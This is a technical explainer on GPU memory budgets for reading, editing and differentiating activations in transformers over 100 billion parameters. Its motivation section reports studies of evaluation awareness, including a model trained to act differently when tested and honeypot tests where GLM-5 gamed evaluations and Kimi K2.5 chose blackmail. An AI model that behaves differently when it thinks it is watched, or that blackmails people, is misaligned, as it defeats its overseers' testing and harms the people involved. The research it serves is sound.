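# GPU memory for hooking and backpropagating through transformers with more than 100 billion parameters

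## What fills GPU memory when a model's internals are read, edited or differentiated

Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. A large language model computes billions of these intermediate numbers for every prompt. Researchers record some of them, change some to see whether the answer changes, or calculate how sensitive the answer is to each one. To do this, they need a copy of the model that they can run and whose internals they can read and change. Researchers outside the companies that train models can therefore only use models whose developers have published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, also called parameters).

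Among published models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, and Kimi K2.5 has 1 trillion. An experiment that takes a few lines of code on a small model may not run at all on models this large, because the model and everything the experiment stores have to fit in GPU memory.

### The model and the hardware

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. In Llama 3.1 405B this vector has 16,384 entries and passes through 126 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, and uses the matches to weight the values it combines. The feed-forward block processes each token separately.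 It expands the vector to a larger width, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result with a matrix called the down projection. Each block adds its output to the token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, another matrix turns the sum into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and these scores (the logits) determine which token is likely to come next. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 are mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many feed-forward blocks and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

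An activation is any value the model computes for a particular input. Unlike the weights, activations change from one prompt to the next.

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a processor that performs thousands of arithmetic operations at once, which suits matrix multiplication. It has its own memory, separate from the computer's main memory, and works at full speed only on numbers stored there. Nvidia's H100, a common research GPU, has 80 GB. A node is one server, typically with four or eight GPUs connected by fast links. A slower network connects the nodes. If a program requests more memory than a GPU has left, it stops with an out-of-memory error, even if it needed the extra space for only a millisecond.

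*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) puts the comfortable limit for a lab with 80 GB GPUs at about 70 billion parameters and describes a leap in difficulty beyond that. A model with 530 billion parameters takes up about 1 TB in a 16-bit format, so just loading it requires several nodes. The researcher must then make the experiment code work with a model split across many GPUs.

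### Three experiments on one prompt

The same paper introduces NNsight, a software library for experiments on model internals, and illustrates it with the prompt "The truth is the" and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. That prompt works for all three basic kinds of experiment. Each uses a hook, a function that the researcher attaches to part of the model. The hook runs when the computation reaches that part and can copy or change the values there.

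Reading is the simplest case. A hook copies the residual stream at the last token of the prompt after, say, layer 16. One vector means little by itself, so the researcher collects vectors from many prompts, labels the prompts (as true or false statements, for instance) and fits a probe, which is a small classifier, usually linear. A linear probe multiplies the vector **h** by learned coefficients **w**, adds a constant, and predicts the label from the result. If the probe works on new prompts, the activations carry information about the label. Researchers then edit the activations to test whether the model uses that information.

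In their example of an edit, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three entries at the input of layer 16's down projection to the value 10, at the last token only. The model then continues the prompt with "lie" instead of "truth". Two other forms of editing are more common in research:

- Steering adds a fixed vector to an activation, so that **h** becomes **h** + α**v**, where **v** is a direction that the researcher associates with some behaviour and α sets the strength.
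- Activation patching swaps in a value from another prompt. The researcher runs "The lie is the", saves an activation, then runs "The truth is the" with the saved value in the same place. If the output moves towards what the other prompt produces, the activation at that place carried some of the difference.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* is an example of the first. The researchers trained a model to behave differently under evaluation, partly on documents saying that it writes Python type hints (optional notes on the kind of data a function takes) during evaluation but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector to the model's activations made it act during evaluation as though it were deployed.

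The third experiment differentiates. The researcher picks an output score *s*, such as the logit for "lie" minus the logit for "truth", and computes its derivative with respect to an activation while holding the weights fixed. This derivative, **g** = ∂*s*/∂**h**, is the activation gradient. It gives an estimate of what patching would do, without the patching:

*s*(**h**′) − *s*(**h**) ≈ **g** · (**h**′ − **h**)

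Here **h**′ is the value from the other prompt. Estimating how much each internal part contributed to an output is called attribution. Patching takes a separate run for every place the researcher wants to test. A forward pass (from prompt to logits) followed by one backward pass (from the score back through the layers) gives the gradient at every place at once. The estimate relies on a straight-line approximation, which can be poor when **h** and **h**′ are far apart.

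Researchers also alter weights or train additional networks on a model's activations. These experiments start from the same three operations and need extra memory.

### Why researchers work on models this large

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took 184 interpretability papers from a 2024 survey and looked up how the largest open-weight model in each scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects on which guessing earns about 25%. Of the papers published from February 2023 up to the 2024 survey, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%. Much stronger open models were available by then, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure may have been part of what kept researchers from studying them. Small models are also quicker to run and easier to analyze, so researchers probably used them partly by preference and partly for lack of hardware.

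A 2026 study by Read and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute gave a more direct reason to work with models this large. They ran open-weight models through honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, showed signs of evaluation gaming, meaning that it behaved differently because it took the scenario for a test. Kimi K2.5, with 1 trillion parameters, showed awareness that it might be in a test, but not gaming. In a blackmail scenario, it mentioned the possibility of a test in roughly a quarter of cases, but it was about as likely to blackmail in those cases as in the rest. The team did not find the same phenomenon in smaller models.

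That last result needs a caveat, because probes do find evaluation awareness in smaller models. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues probed 15 models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that evaluation awareness follows a power law with model size. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six models of 7 to 49 billion parameters and looks for awareness in their activations, their written output and their responses to steering. In the Olmo models, which have public checkpoints from every stage of training, awareness was present before any fine-tuning, grew during supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off, while the effects of steering kept growing at each stage.

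A small model may therefore be enough for studying how a network represents that it is being tested, but gaming the test is harder to study in small models. The steering experiment with type hints needed a model that the researchers had trained for the purpose, whereas GLM-5 showed the behaviour as released. The institute's team has since tried steering on GLM-5 itself. Checking whether the power law continues above 70 billion parameters also requires reading activations from larger models.

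### What each experiment has to hold

Eight kinds of data can take up GPU memory during this work:

- weights, which every pass through the model uses
- the KV cache, which holds the keys and values of past tokens (or a compressed form of them) so that a model generating text need not recompute them for each new token
- captured activations, the copies that a researcher's hooks keep
- stored activations, the values that the forward pass keeps so that the backward pass can compute gradients. The software keeps these automatically, whether or not the researcher wants to look at them
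- activation gradients
- weight gradients, the derivatives of a score with respect to the weights, with one number for every weight
- optimizer states, the running averages that a training algorithm keeps for every weight
- temporary workspace, which covers scratch space for individual operations and memory that the software reserves without using.

The table sets these against the three experiments, with ordinary training of the whole model in the last column for comparison.

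| Item | Reading | Editing | Attribution | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KV cache | Only when generating text | Only when generating text | No, for a fixed prompt | No |
| Captured activations | Yes | Patching: the saved values. Steering: only the vector | Those that enter the estimate | No |
| Stored activations | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Activation gradients | No | No | Yes | Yes |
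| Weight gradients | No | No | No | Yes |
| Optimizer states | No | No | No | Yes |
| Workspace | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reading and editing a model's internals takes little more memory than running the model. The "No" entries for stored activations hold only if the researcher switches off gradient tracking. Otherwise PyTorch, the library that most of this research uses, stores activations for a backward pass even if none is run.

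### Why attribution costs less than training

Attribution and training both run a backward pass, so it is tempting to budget for attribution with a rule of thumb from training. The result is far too high. Take a single matrix inside the model, which turns an input **x** into an output **y** = *W***x**. When the backward pass reaches it, the gradient of the score with respect to **y** is already known. Two different products can follow:

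∂*s*/∂**x** = *W*ᵀ (∂*s*/∂**y**)

∂*s*/∂*W* = (∂*s*/∂**y**) **x**ᵀ

At each weight matrix *W*, the backward pass computes two products, an activation gradient and a weight gradient. The layers below need the activation gradient to continue the calculation. Training uses the weight gradient only to update *W*, and no other step of the backward pass depends on it. An attribution experiment doesn't change *W*, so it can skip the weight gradient at every matrix in the model and needs no optimizer.

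Freezing the weights, so that the software computes no gradients for them, saves a lot of memory because weight gradients and optimizer state both grow with the number of weights. A common training recipe uses 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for the two running averages of the Adam optimizer. Attribution with frozen weights needs only the 2 bytes for the weight, or 2 GB per billion parameters instead of 16 GB. Both methods also need memory for stored activations and activation gradients, though freezing the weights reduces what the forward pass has to store.

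PyTorch normally marks a loaded model's weights as needing gradients, so a single backward call creates a gradient for every weight, and these gradients take up as much memory as the weights themselves. Turning this setting off for all weights prevents that, but the backward pass then fails with an error because nothing is marked as needing a gradient. The researcher has to mark an activation instead, often the token vectors that enter the first layer.

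### Bytes per number, and the general sum

The size of each item is its count of numbers times the bytes per number. The older standard format, fp32, uses 4 bytes. Most models now run in bf16, which uses 2 bytes and covers about the same range as fp32 but keeps only two or three significant digits. FP8 formats use 1 byte. A 4-bit format uses half a byte, which allows only 16 values, so blocks of numbers share a scale factor that scales those values to the block's range. With one 8-bit scale factor for every 32 numbers, each number takes 4.25 bits on average. Storing numbers in fewer bits is called quantization. Researchers often quantize the weights but leave the activations in bf16, so only the weights shrink.

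For any of the three experiments, the requirement is then:

**peak memory per GPU = weights + cache + captured activations + stored activations + gradients + workspace**

Every term refers to what one GPU holds at the moment of highest use. A run on 16 GPUs fails if any one of them runs out of memory, even if the other 15 have space to spare. Adding up each term's maximum can overstate the requirement, because the terms peak at different times. In attribution, for example, stored activations build up during the forward pass and peak when the backward pass begins. The backward pass then releases them layer by layer.

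Unless stated otherwise, the figures from here on are for one sequence of 2,048 tokens with bf16 activations, in decimal gigabytes. The cache, the captured activations, the stored activations and much of the workspace grow with the number of tokens. The weights take the same space at any sequence length. For Llama 3.1 405B in bf16, they take about 810 GB, slightly more than ten H100s can hold.

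## Memory for weights and the key-value cache at each precision

A researcher can calculate the size of the weights and the KV cache from a few published dimensions before running anything. For a 2,048-token prompt, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take several hundred times as much memory as the cache. At 100,000 tokens, the cache alone would fill most of an H100.

### Dimensions of three models

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every token passes through all the weights in every layer. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3 are mixture-of-experts models, whose feed-forward blocks are called experts. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published K3's weights in July 2026 and those of K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version, in November.

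An attention block runs many small attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head works with short vectors, whose length is the head size.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405.8 billion | 671 billion | 2.78 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | All | 37 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers | 126 | 61 | 93 |
| Width of the residual stream | 16,384 | 7,168 | 7,168 |
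| Attention heads | 128 | 128 | 96 |
| Head size | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Feed-forward width | 53,248 | 2,048 per expert | 3,072 per expert |
| Experts the router chooses from | None | 256 | 896 |
| Experts it picks per token | None | 8 | 16 |

Most of these figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Llama's head size comes from *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026).

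### From parameters to gigabytes

**weight memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

Llama's parameter count can be calculated from its dimensions. Each layer has two attention matrices of 16,384 × 16,384 (for queries and the attention output), two of 16,384 × 1,024 (for keys and values) and three feed-forward matrices of 16,384 × 53,248. Each layer therefore has 3.19 billion parameters, and the 126 layers have 401.6 billion. The input and output vectors for the vocabulary add 4.2 billion. At 16 bits each, the total of 405.8 billion parameters takes 812 GB.

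Scale factors add to the bits per parameter. For FP8 weights the addition is usually too small to matter: one 32-bit factor for a block of 128 × 128 weights adds 0.002 bits to each. In 4-bit formats the blocks are much smaller. *MXCode* (2026) gives the general cost:

**effective bits = bits per number + bits per scale factor ÷ numbers per block**

Two such formats are common, and both store each number as a 4-bit code for a sign and one of the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. MXFP4, an open standard, adds one 8-bit scale factor for every 32 numbers, so each number takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits. NVIDIA's NVFP4 adds an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits.

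| Model | bf16 | FP8 | NVFP4 | MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 812 GB | 406 GB | 228 GB | 216 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 377 GB | 356 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 5,560 GB | 2,780 GB | 1,564 GB | 1,477 GB |

The extra quarter of a bit in NVFP4 improves precision. An MXFP4 scale factor can only be a power of two. NVFP4 has eight possible factors from each power of two up to the next, as *Golden Ruler* (2026) explains, so a block's scale can match its contents more closely. *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!* (2026) reports that NVFP4 has lower rounding error and better accuracy but a narrower range of scales. The same 4-bit codes stand for different numbers in the two formats, so a researcher who reports results from a 4-bit model should name the format.

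### Kimi K3: the formula against the published files

The table assumes that every weight has the same format, which is rarely true of a released model. For K3's roughly 2.8 trillion parameters, the MXFP4 formula gives 1.49 TB, but the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded the files and measured 1.56 TB.

A breakdown by AMD (2026) explains the difference. Only the experts that the router chooses from are in MXFP4. They have 92 layers × 896 experts × 3 matrices × 3,584 × 3,072 = 2.723 trillion parameters. K3 halves the width of each token's vector to 3,584 before these experts process it. At 4.25 bits per parameter, they take 1,446.5 GB, which matches the figure AMD found in the files. The remaining 114.4 GB holds about 57 billion parameters in bf16. Attention accounts for 72 GB of it, and the two shared experts, which process every token, account for 24 GB. Those 57 billion parameters would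 take 30 GB in MXFP4, so leaving them in bf16 adds 84 GB. Rounding the parameter count from 2.78 trillion up to 2.8 trillion offsets about 11 GB of that.

Moonshot AI trained K3 with 4-bit expert weights from the fine-tuning stage onward and released it in that form. Expanding the files to bf16 would more than triple their size without adding information. NVIDIA's NVFP4 conversion on Hugging Face, which also converts attention matrices to FP8, should take about 1,610 GB by the same arithmetic, slightly more than the original. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) gives the same file size, 1.56 TB, for K3.1 Pro as for K3.

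### Why every expert has to be in memory

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (5.5%) for each token. This reduces computation but not the memory for weights, because the next token may need different experts. A 2,048-token prompt makes 16,384 expert choices in each MoE layer, an average of 64 for each of the 256 experts. Even with 100 tokens, random routing would leave only about 4% of a layer's experts unused. Real routers spread tokens less evenly, but nobody knows which experts a prompt will skip until it reaches the layer.

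An experiment that only reads activations from one layer still requires loading the experts in the layers below, because that layer's input depends on them. The weights of later layers can be left out. If the researcher only wants activations from layer 30, the run can stop there.

### The cache with ordinary keys and values

In the original transformer design, every head adds its own key and value to the KV cache for every token. Llama 3.1 405B uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share a key and a value. It has 128 heads for queries but only 8 key-value (KV) heads. The cache therefore grows with each token by:

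**2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number**

For Llama in bf16, the cache takes 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists the same figure. The first 2 counts one key and one value, and the last 2 is the number of bytes in a bf16 value. A 2,048-token prompt takes 1.06 GB. If query heads didn't share keys and values, the cache would be 16 times larger, or 17 GB.

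### The compressed cache in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 shrinks the cache further with multi-head latent attention. At each layer, a matrix compresses the token's 7,168-entry vector into a latent vector of 512 entries. Two other matrices can rebuild the keys and values of all 128 heads from it. Information about the token's position goes into a separate key of 64 entries, which all heads share. The cache keeps only the latent vector and the position key:

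(512 + 64) × 61 layers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes per token

Full keys and values for every head would take 57 times as much. But the cache doesn't store individual keys and values, so an interpretability researcher who wants to patch the value of one head has to rebuild it from the latent vector. Editing the latent vector changes the keys and values of all 128 heads.

### Layers whose memory does not grow

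Many models from late 2026 go further and give most of their layers no growing cache at all. K3 has 24 layers with latent attention and 69 with Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. Each head of a linear-attention layer keeps a 128 × 128 matrix **S** in place of a list of past keys and values. In the simplest version, every token adds the product of its key and value to the matrix, and a query reads from it:

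**S** ← **S** + **k** **v**ᵀ, output = **S**ᵀ**q**

The matrix is the same size after a million tokens as after one, but old entries interfere with new ones. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, describes two changes that Kimi Delta Attention makes to limit this interference. For each key, it writes only the difference between the new value and the value already in the matrix, and it fades each of the 128 rows at its own rate.

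These matrices hold 96 × 128 × 128 = 1.57 million numbers per layer, and AMD assumes 4 bytes for each. Over 69 layers, with a small extra buffer, this comes to 0.45 GB per sequence. K3's growing cache needs 24 × 576 × 2 = 27,648 bytes per token, so for a prompt of 2,048 tokens the fixed part is about eight times as large as the growing part.

K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 fixed-size layers and adds an indexer to the other 24. For each query, the indexer selects up to 2,048 past tokens to attend to. This saves computation but doesn't shrink the cache, because every past token must stay available for later queries. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 33 KiB per token for K3.1 Pro and 27 KiB for K3 (1 KiB is 1,024 bytes). The difference matches one additional 128-entry vector per token in each of the 24 layers.

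| Model | Growing cache per token | 2,048 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516,096 bytes | 1.06 GB | 67.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70,272 bytes | 0.14 GB | 9.2 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with its fixed part | 33,792 bytes | 0.52 GB | 4.9 GB |

All three rows assume bf16 for the growing part. FP8 would halve it.

Cache size per token varies widely among the current designs in Raschka's gallery. One of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, with 120 billion parameters, needs 8 KiB per token because only 8 of its layers have a growing cache. Tencent's Hy4, with 770 billion parameters and latent attention throughout, needs 93 KiB, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, with about 1 trillion parameters, needs 350 KiB.

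That last figure is too high for long prompts. Most layers in the MiMo models use a sliding window of 128 tokens, so their cache stops growing at that length, but the gallery's figure includes them in full. For the smaller MiMo-V2.5, the listed 217.5 KiB consists of 195 KiB for 39 sliding-window layers and 22.5 KiB for 9 layers that attend to the whole text. After the first 128 tokens, only the 22.5 KiB continues to accumulate, which is less than in K3.

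### Which experiments need a cache

Only experiments that generate text need one, such as those that steer a model while it writes or record activations over a long answer. In a single pass over a fixed prompt, the model can discard each layer's keys and values once it has finished with that layer, but the software may keep them anyway. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use to load models, builds a cache by default even for one forward pass. For 64 prompts of 2,048 tokens on Llama, that wastes 68 GB, and setting `use_cache=False` avoids it. (Gradients are a separate matter, since a backward pass needs some keys and values again.)

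Patching doesn't require a cache, but using one can save a lot of computation. Suppose a researcher patches token 2,000 of a 2,048-token prompt, once at each of Llama's 126 layers. A token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the patch cannot affect the first 1,999. The researcher can run those once, keep their cache, and compute only the last 49 tokens for each patch. The experiment then processes about 8,200 tokens instead of 258,000. After each run, the researcher has to trim the cache back to its first 1,999 entries.

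For K3 that last step is harder, because the linear-attention layers overwrite their matrices with every token and nothing can remove a token afterwards. The researcher has to copy the fixed-size state at token 1,999 and restore the copy before each patch. The same problem arises when vLLM, a program for running language models, reuses shared beginnings of prompts. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes how the program saves copies of the state at the ends of prompts and at chosen intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens, because a copy at every token would take far too much memory.

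Steering also limits cache reuse. Adding a vector to the prompt's tokens at layer 40 changes their keys and values in every later layer, so a steered run can't reuse the cache from an unsteered one. A sweep over steering strengths needs a new cache for each strength.

### What fits on one eight-GPU node

An H100 has 80 GB of memory and an H200 has 141 GB. A node of eight H200s has 1,128 GB, according to vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026). NVIDIA's DGX B200 server has 180 GB per GPU. The B300 has 288 GB, according to vLLM (2026). AMD lists 288 GiB (309 GB) for its MI355X. For the next generation, NVIDIA has announced 288 GB per Rubin GPU, and AMD has announced 432 GB per MI455X.

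The next table shows how many gigabytes each node has left after loading the weights, or how many it lacks.

| Weights | 8 × H100 (640 GB) | 8 × H200 (1,128 GB) | 8 × B200 (1,440 GB) | 8 × B300 (2,304 GB) | 8 × MI355X (2,474 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, bf16 | 172 short | 316 left | 628 left | 1,492 left | 1,662 left |
| Llama 3.1 405B, FP8 | 234 left | 722 left | 1,034 left | 1,898 left | 2,068 left |
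| DeepSeek-V3, bf16 | 702 short | 214 short | 98 left | 962 left | 1,132 left |
| DeepSeek-V3, FP8 | 31 short | 457 left | 769 left | 1,633 left | 1,803 left |
| DeepSeek-V3, NVFP4 | 263 left | 751 left | 1,063 left | 1,927 left | 2,097 left |
| Kimi K3, as published | 921 short | 433 short | 121 short | 743 left | 913 left |

An H200 node can hold Llama in bf16 or DeepSeek-V3 in FP8, with room for a cache and captured activations. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 in bf16 fit on a B200 node, but they leave only 98 GB, or about 12 GB per GPU, for everything else, which is too little in practice. The configurations in the 4-bit rows may not support backpropagation, because software that runs a quantized model can't always compute gradients through it.

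Splitting a model also takes some extra memory, because each GPU needs its own copy of certain matrices. AMD calculates 205 GB of weights per GPU for K3 on eight GPUs, or 1,640 GB in total. Each B300 would then have 83 GB left. vLLM's developers write that K3 "can barely fit" on a node of eight B300s, but they have to reserve memory for many users' long conversations at once. One prompt of 2,048 tokens needs about half a gigabyte of cache.

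On older hardware, K3 takes several nodes. The *Kimi K3* guide for SGLang, another program that runs language models, lists two nodes of H200s or B200s, or four of H100s. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s with the full context length of one million tokens. In its announcement of the model, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators for efficient serving, though the weights fit on far fewer.

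## Memory for hooks that capture or edit activations

A hook that saves activations needs memory for what it saves, on top of what the model needs to run. Five numbers determine how much:

**capture memory in bytes = tokens × width × layers × sites × bytes per number**

"Tokens" is the total number of positions the researcher keeps across all prompts. "Sites" is the number of hooked places in each layer, and "width" is the number of values a site has for each token.

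Capturing the residual stream after every layer of Llama 3.1 405B takes 16,384 × 126 × 2 bytes, or 4.13 MB, per token. A prompt of 2,048 tokens takes 8.5 GB, about 1% of the size of the bf16 weights. The same capture takes 1.8 GB for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.7 GB for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 needs less than a third as much memory as Llama, despite having almost seven times as many parameters, because the memory per token depends only on width and depth, which extra experts don't change.

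Researchers usually need more than one prompt, and saving the activations for every token of 10,000 such prompts on Llama would take 85 TB. A linear probe often needs only the last token of each prompt, which reduces the total to 41 GB, or 0.33 GB for a single layer. Converting the values to fp32 inside the hook doubles these figures.

### How the site changes the size

TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), a page of annotated source code, lists the shapes of the activations that this interpretability library can save. Applying those shapes to every layer of Llama 3.1 405B gives the following sizes.

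| Site | Values per token in each layer | One token | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | 2,048 | 0.52 MB | 1.06 GB |
| Residual stream, or one block's output | 16,384 | 4.13 MB | 8.5 GB |
| Attention heads in their own space | 128 × 128 | 4.13 MB | 8.5 GB |
| Feed-forward neurons | 53,248 | 13.4 MB | 27.5 GB |
| Attention weights | 128 × 2,048 | 66 MB | 135 GB |
| Attention heads at full residual width | 128 × 16,384 | 528 MB | 1,082 GB |

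Neurons are the values inside the feed-forward block, just before the down projection. In DeepSeek-V3, the 8 experts that the router picks for a token have 8 × 2,048 = 16,384 neurons to save. The hook must also save the router's choices, because without them the stored values can't be matched to neurons.

Attention weights record how strongly each token attends to each earlier one. Only their row in the table grows with the square of the prompt length, so doubling the prompt quadruples the 135 GB. Fast attention software never writes out the full matrix of weights, so a researcher who wants it has to switch to a slower implementation.

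The activations in the last row take more memory than the model. For each head, part of the attention output matrix turns the head's 128 values into a 16,384-entry vector that is added to the residual stream. Normally the software computes the sum of these vectors over all 128 heads in one matrix multiplication, without creating each vector separately. TransformerLens can create the separate vectors, but leaves this off by default because of the memory it takes on large models, according to TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformerConfig*. For one layer and 2,048 tokens, the separate vectors take 8.6 GB, even if the hook saves none of them.

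Researchers usually want them in order to measure how much each head pushed the model towards one answer. That doesn't require the full-width vectors. Let **z** be a head's own output, *W* its part of the output matrix, and **u** the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit for "lie" over the logit for "truth". If the researcher treats the final normalization as a fixed scaling, the head's contribution is:

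**u** · (*W***z**) = (*W*ᵀ**u**) · **z**

The right-hand side maps the direction into the head's space once. Each token then needs only a dot product between two 128-dimensional vectors, so the 8.5 GB capture is enough.

Other captures are redundant because the residual stream is a running sum. Subtracting its value before a block from its value after gives that block's output, so storing the stream and both blocks' outputs saves some of the same information twice. The subtraction is imprecise in bf16 when the stream is much larger than the block's output, which can justify saving the output directly. Saving everything is rarely justified. For Llama, the sites on the TransformerLens list would take roughly 400 GB excluding the full-width heads, and attention tables account for two thirds of that.

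### Models with several residual streams

Several large models released in 2026 replace the single residual stream with hyper-connections, which keep several parallel streams for each token and learn how to mix them. *mHC* (2025), which describes the constrained version that DeepSeek adopted, gives four as the typical number of streams. The layers keep their ordinary width, so the extra streams add little computation.

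Multiple residual streams increase the memory needed for a capture. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger V4-Pro has 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and four streams. DeepSeek-V3 has the same number of layers and the same width, so capturing V4-Pro's complete residual state takes four times as much memory: 3.5 MB per token instead of 0.87 MB, or 7.2 GB instead of 1.8 GB for 2,048 tokens. Raschka also lists four streams for Tencent's Hy4 and for the model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

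A researcher can avoid most of the increase by hooking a block's input instead of the streams. In the 314-billion-parameter model described in the technical report *Motif 3* (2026), each attention or feed-forward block combines the four streams into one input vector, then distributes its output over the streams while mixing them. A hook on the combined input stores one vector of ordinary width, but it leaves out whatever the streams are carrying for later layers.

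A hook can also save memory by storing only the sum of the four streams. Each column of Motif 3's mixing matrix adds up to one, so mixing leaves the sum unchanged and only the blocks' outputs alter it. The sum isn't enough to determine a later block's input, because each block weights the streams differently.

Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro have eight "Block Attention Residual" groups. Layers draw on the outputs of earlier groups with learned weights, instead of using a plain running sum through the whole model. Each layer's input is still one vector of 7,168 values.

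Hooks can also run more times than the model has layers. GLM-5.4 sends every token through 28 of its 78 layers twice, so hooks on all layers run 106 times in one forward pass. If the script stores results by layer number, the second result from each repeated layer overwrites the first. If it appends results to a list, it uses 36% more memory than it would for one result per layer.

### What an edit has to hold

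Editing activations needs almost no extra memory. A steering vector for one layer of Llama takes 33 KB, and separate vectors for all layers take 4.13 MB in total. These sizes don't depend on prompt length, because the hook adds the same vector at every token. The addition may briefly create a second copy of the layer's output (67 MB for 2,048 tokens), which PyTorch can release as soon as the next layer has used it. In a model with four residual streams, a vector that covers all of them is four times as long.

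Finding a steering vector can take more memory than applying it. A common method subtracts the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. Keeping a running sum for each set avoids storing every activation, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of prompts. The sums should be in fp32, because bf16 soon rounds away small additions to a large total.

A patching hook needs the donor prompt's values only at the positions it replaces, which take 33 KB per token per layer. Testing every token and layer in turn uses 8.5 GB of donor values in total, but each run uses only a small part, so the rest can stay in CPU memory. Gradient-based attribution compares two prompts at many places at once, so it may need both sets of activations in GPU memory together.

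### Hooks that keep more than the researcher asked for

The formula gives the size of what the researcher meant to save. A hook can easily keep far more in memory, and the program gives no warning until memory runs out.

The most common mistake is probably saving a slice without copying it. Suppose a hook saves `output[:, -1, :]`, the last token's vector, at each layer of Llama. PyTorch's *Tensor Views* (2026) explains that a basic slice is a view, which shares the original tensor's memory. Each 33 KB vector therefore keeps its layer's entire 67 MB output in memory. Across all layers, that takes 8.5 GB per prompt, when the vectors themselves need only 4.13 MB. On a node of eight H200s with 316 GB left after loading the weights, the run would be out of memory by the 38th prompt.

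Memory use that grows with prompt length, even though the hook saves only one token, is the sign of this problem. It can also make saved files larger. In an example from PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, saving a slice of five numbers writes all 999 numbers of the original tensor. Calling `.clone()` on the slice copies only the selected values, which solves both problems. The copy also stays unchanged if later code modifies the layer's output in place, whereas a view would change with it.

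Leaving gradient tracking on causes a larger leak, because PyTorch keeps the stored activations while any result that depends on them exists. Saving one number per prompt, such as the loss, can keep all the stored activations from every run in memory, including those from layers without hooks. Memory use then rises much faster than the formula predicts and drops only when the researcher deletes the saved results. A saved tensor whose `requires_grad` attribute is true confirms the cause.

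Running the model inside `torch.no_grad()` or `torch.inference_mode()` prevents PyTorch from recording the autograd graph. `torch.inference_mode()` is slightly faster, but the researcher must clone the tensors it produces before training a probe on them. Calling `.detach()` in the hook is less effective because it disconnects only the saved tensor from the graph, and the model's output still keeps the graph in memory until the researcher discards that output. A detached slice is also still a view, so it keeps the full tensor in memory unless the researcher clones the slice and saves only the copy.

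During text generation, the usual problem is that the list of saved activations keeps growing. According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the library's generation function can return the hidden states of every layer for each generated token. On Llama, this adds 4.13 MB per token, eight times the growth of the KV cache. A 10,000-token answer accumulates 41 GB, and the run may fail only after many minutes. Hooking only the layers of interest helps most, and moving the results to CPU memory every few hundred tokens limits how much GPU memory the remaining activations use.

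Two smaller leaks are common in notebooks. A hook stays attached until the researcher removes it, so running the same cell twice attaches two hooks that each save a copy. The other leak occurs when a script catches an out-of-memory error and retries with fewer prompts. PyTorch's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that the retry often fails because, inside Python's `except` block, the error object still refers to the failed run's tensors and keeps them in memory. The retry has to come after that block.

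### Logits for every layer

The logit lens, a popular way to inspect intermediate layers, applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to the residual stream partway through. This shows which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 entries, so each 16,384-entry residual vector produces a logit vector almost eight times as long. Storing the logits for all 126 layers and 2,048 tokens takes 66 GB in bf16, or 132 GB in fp32.

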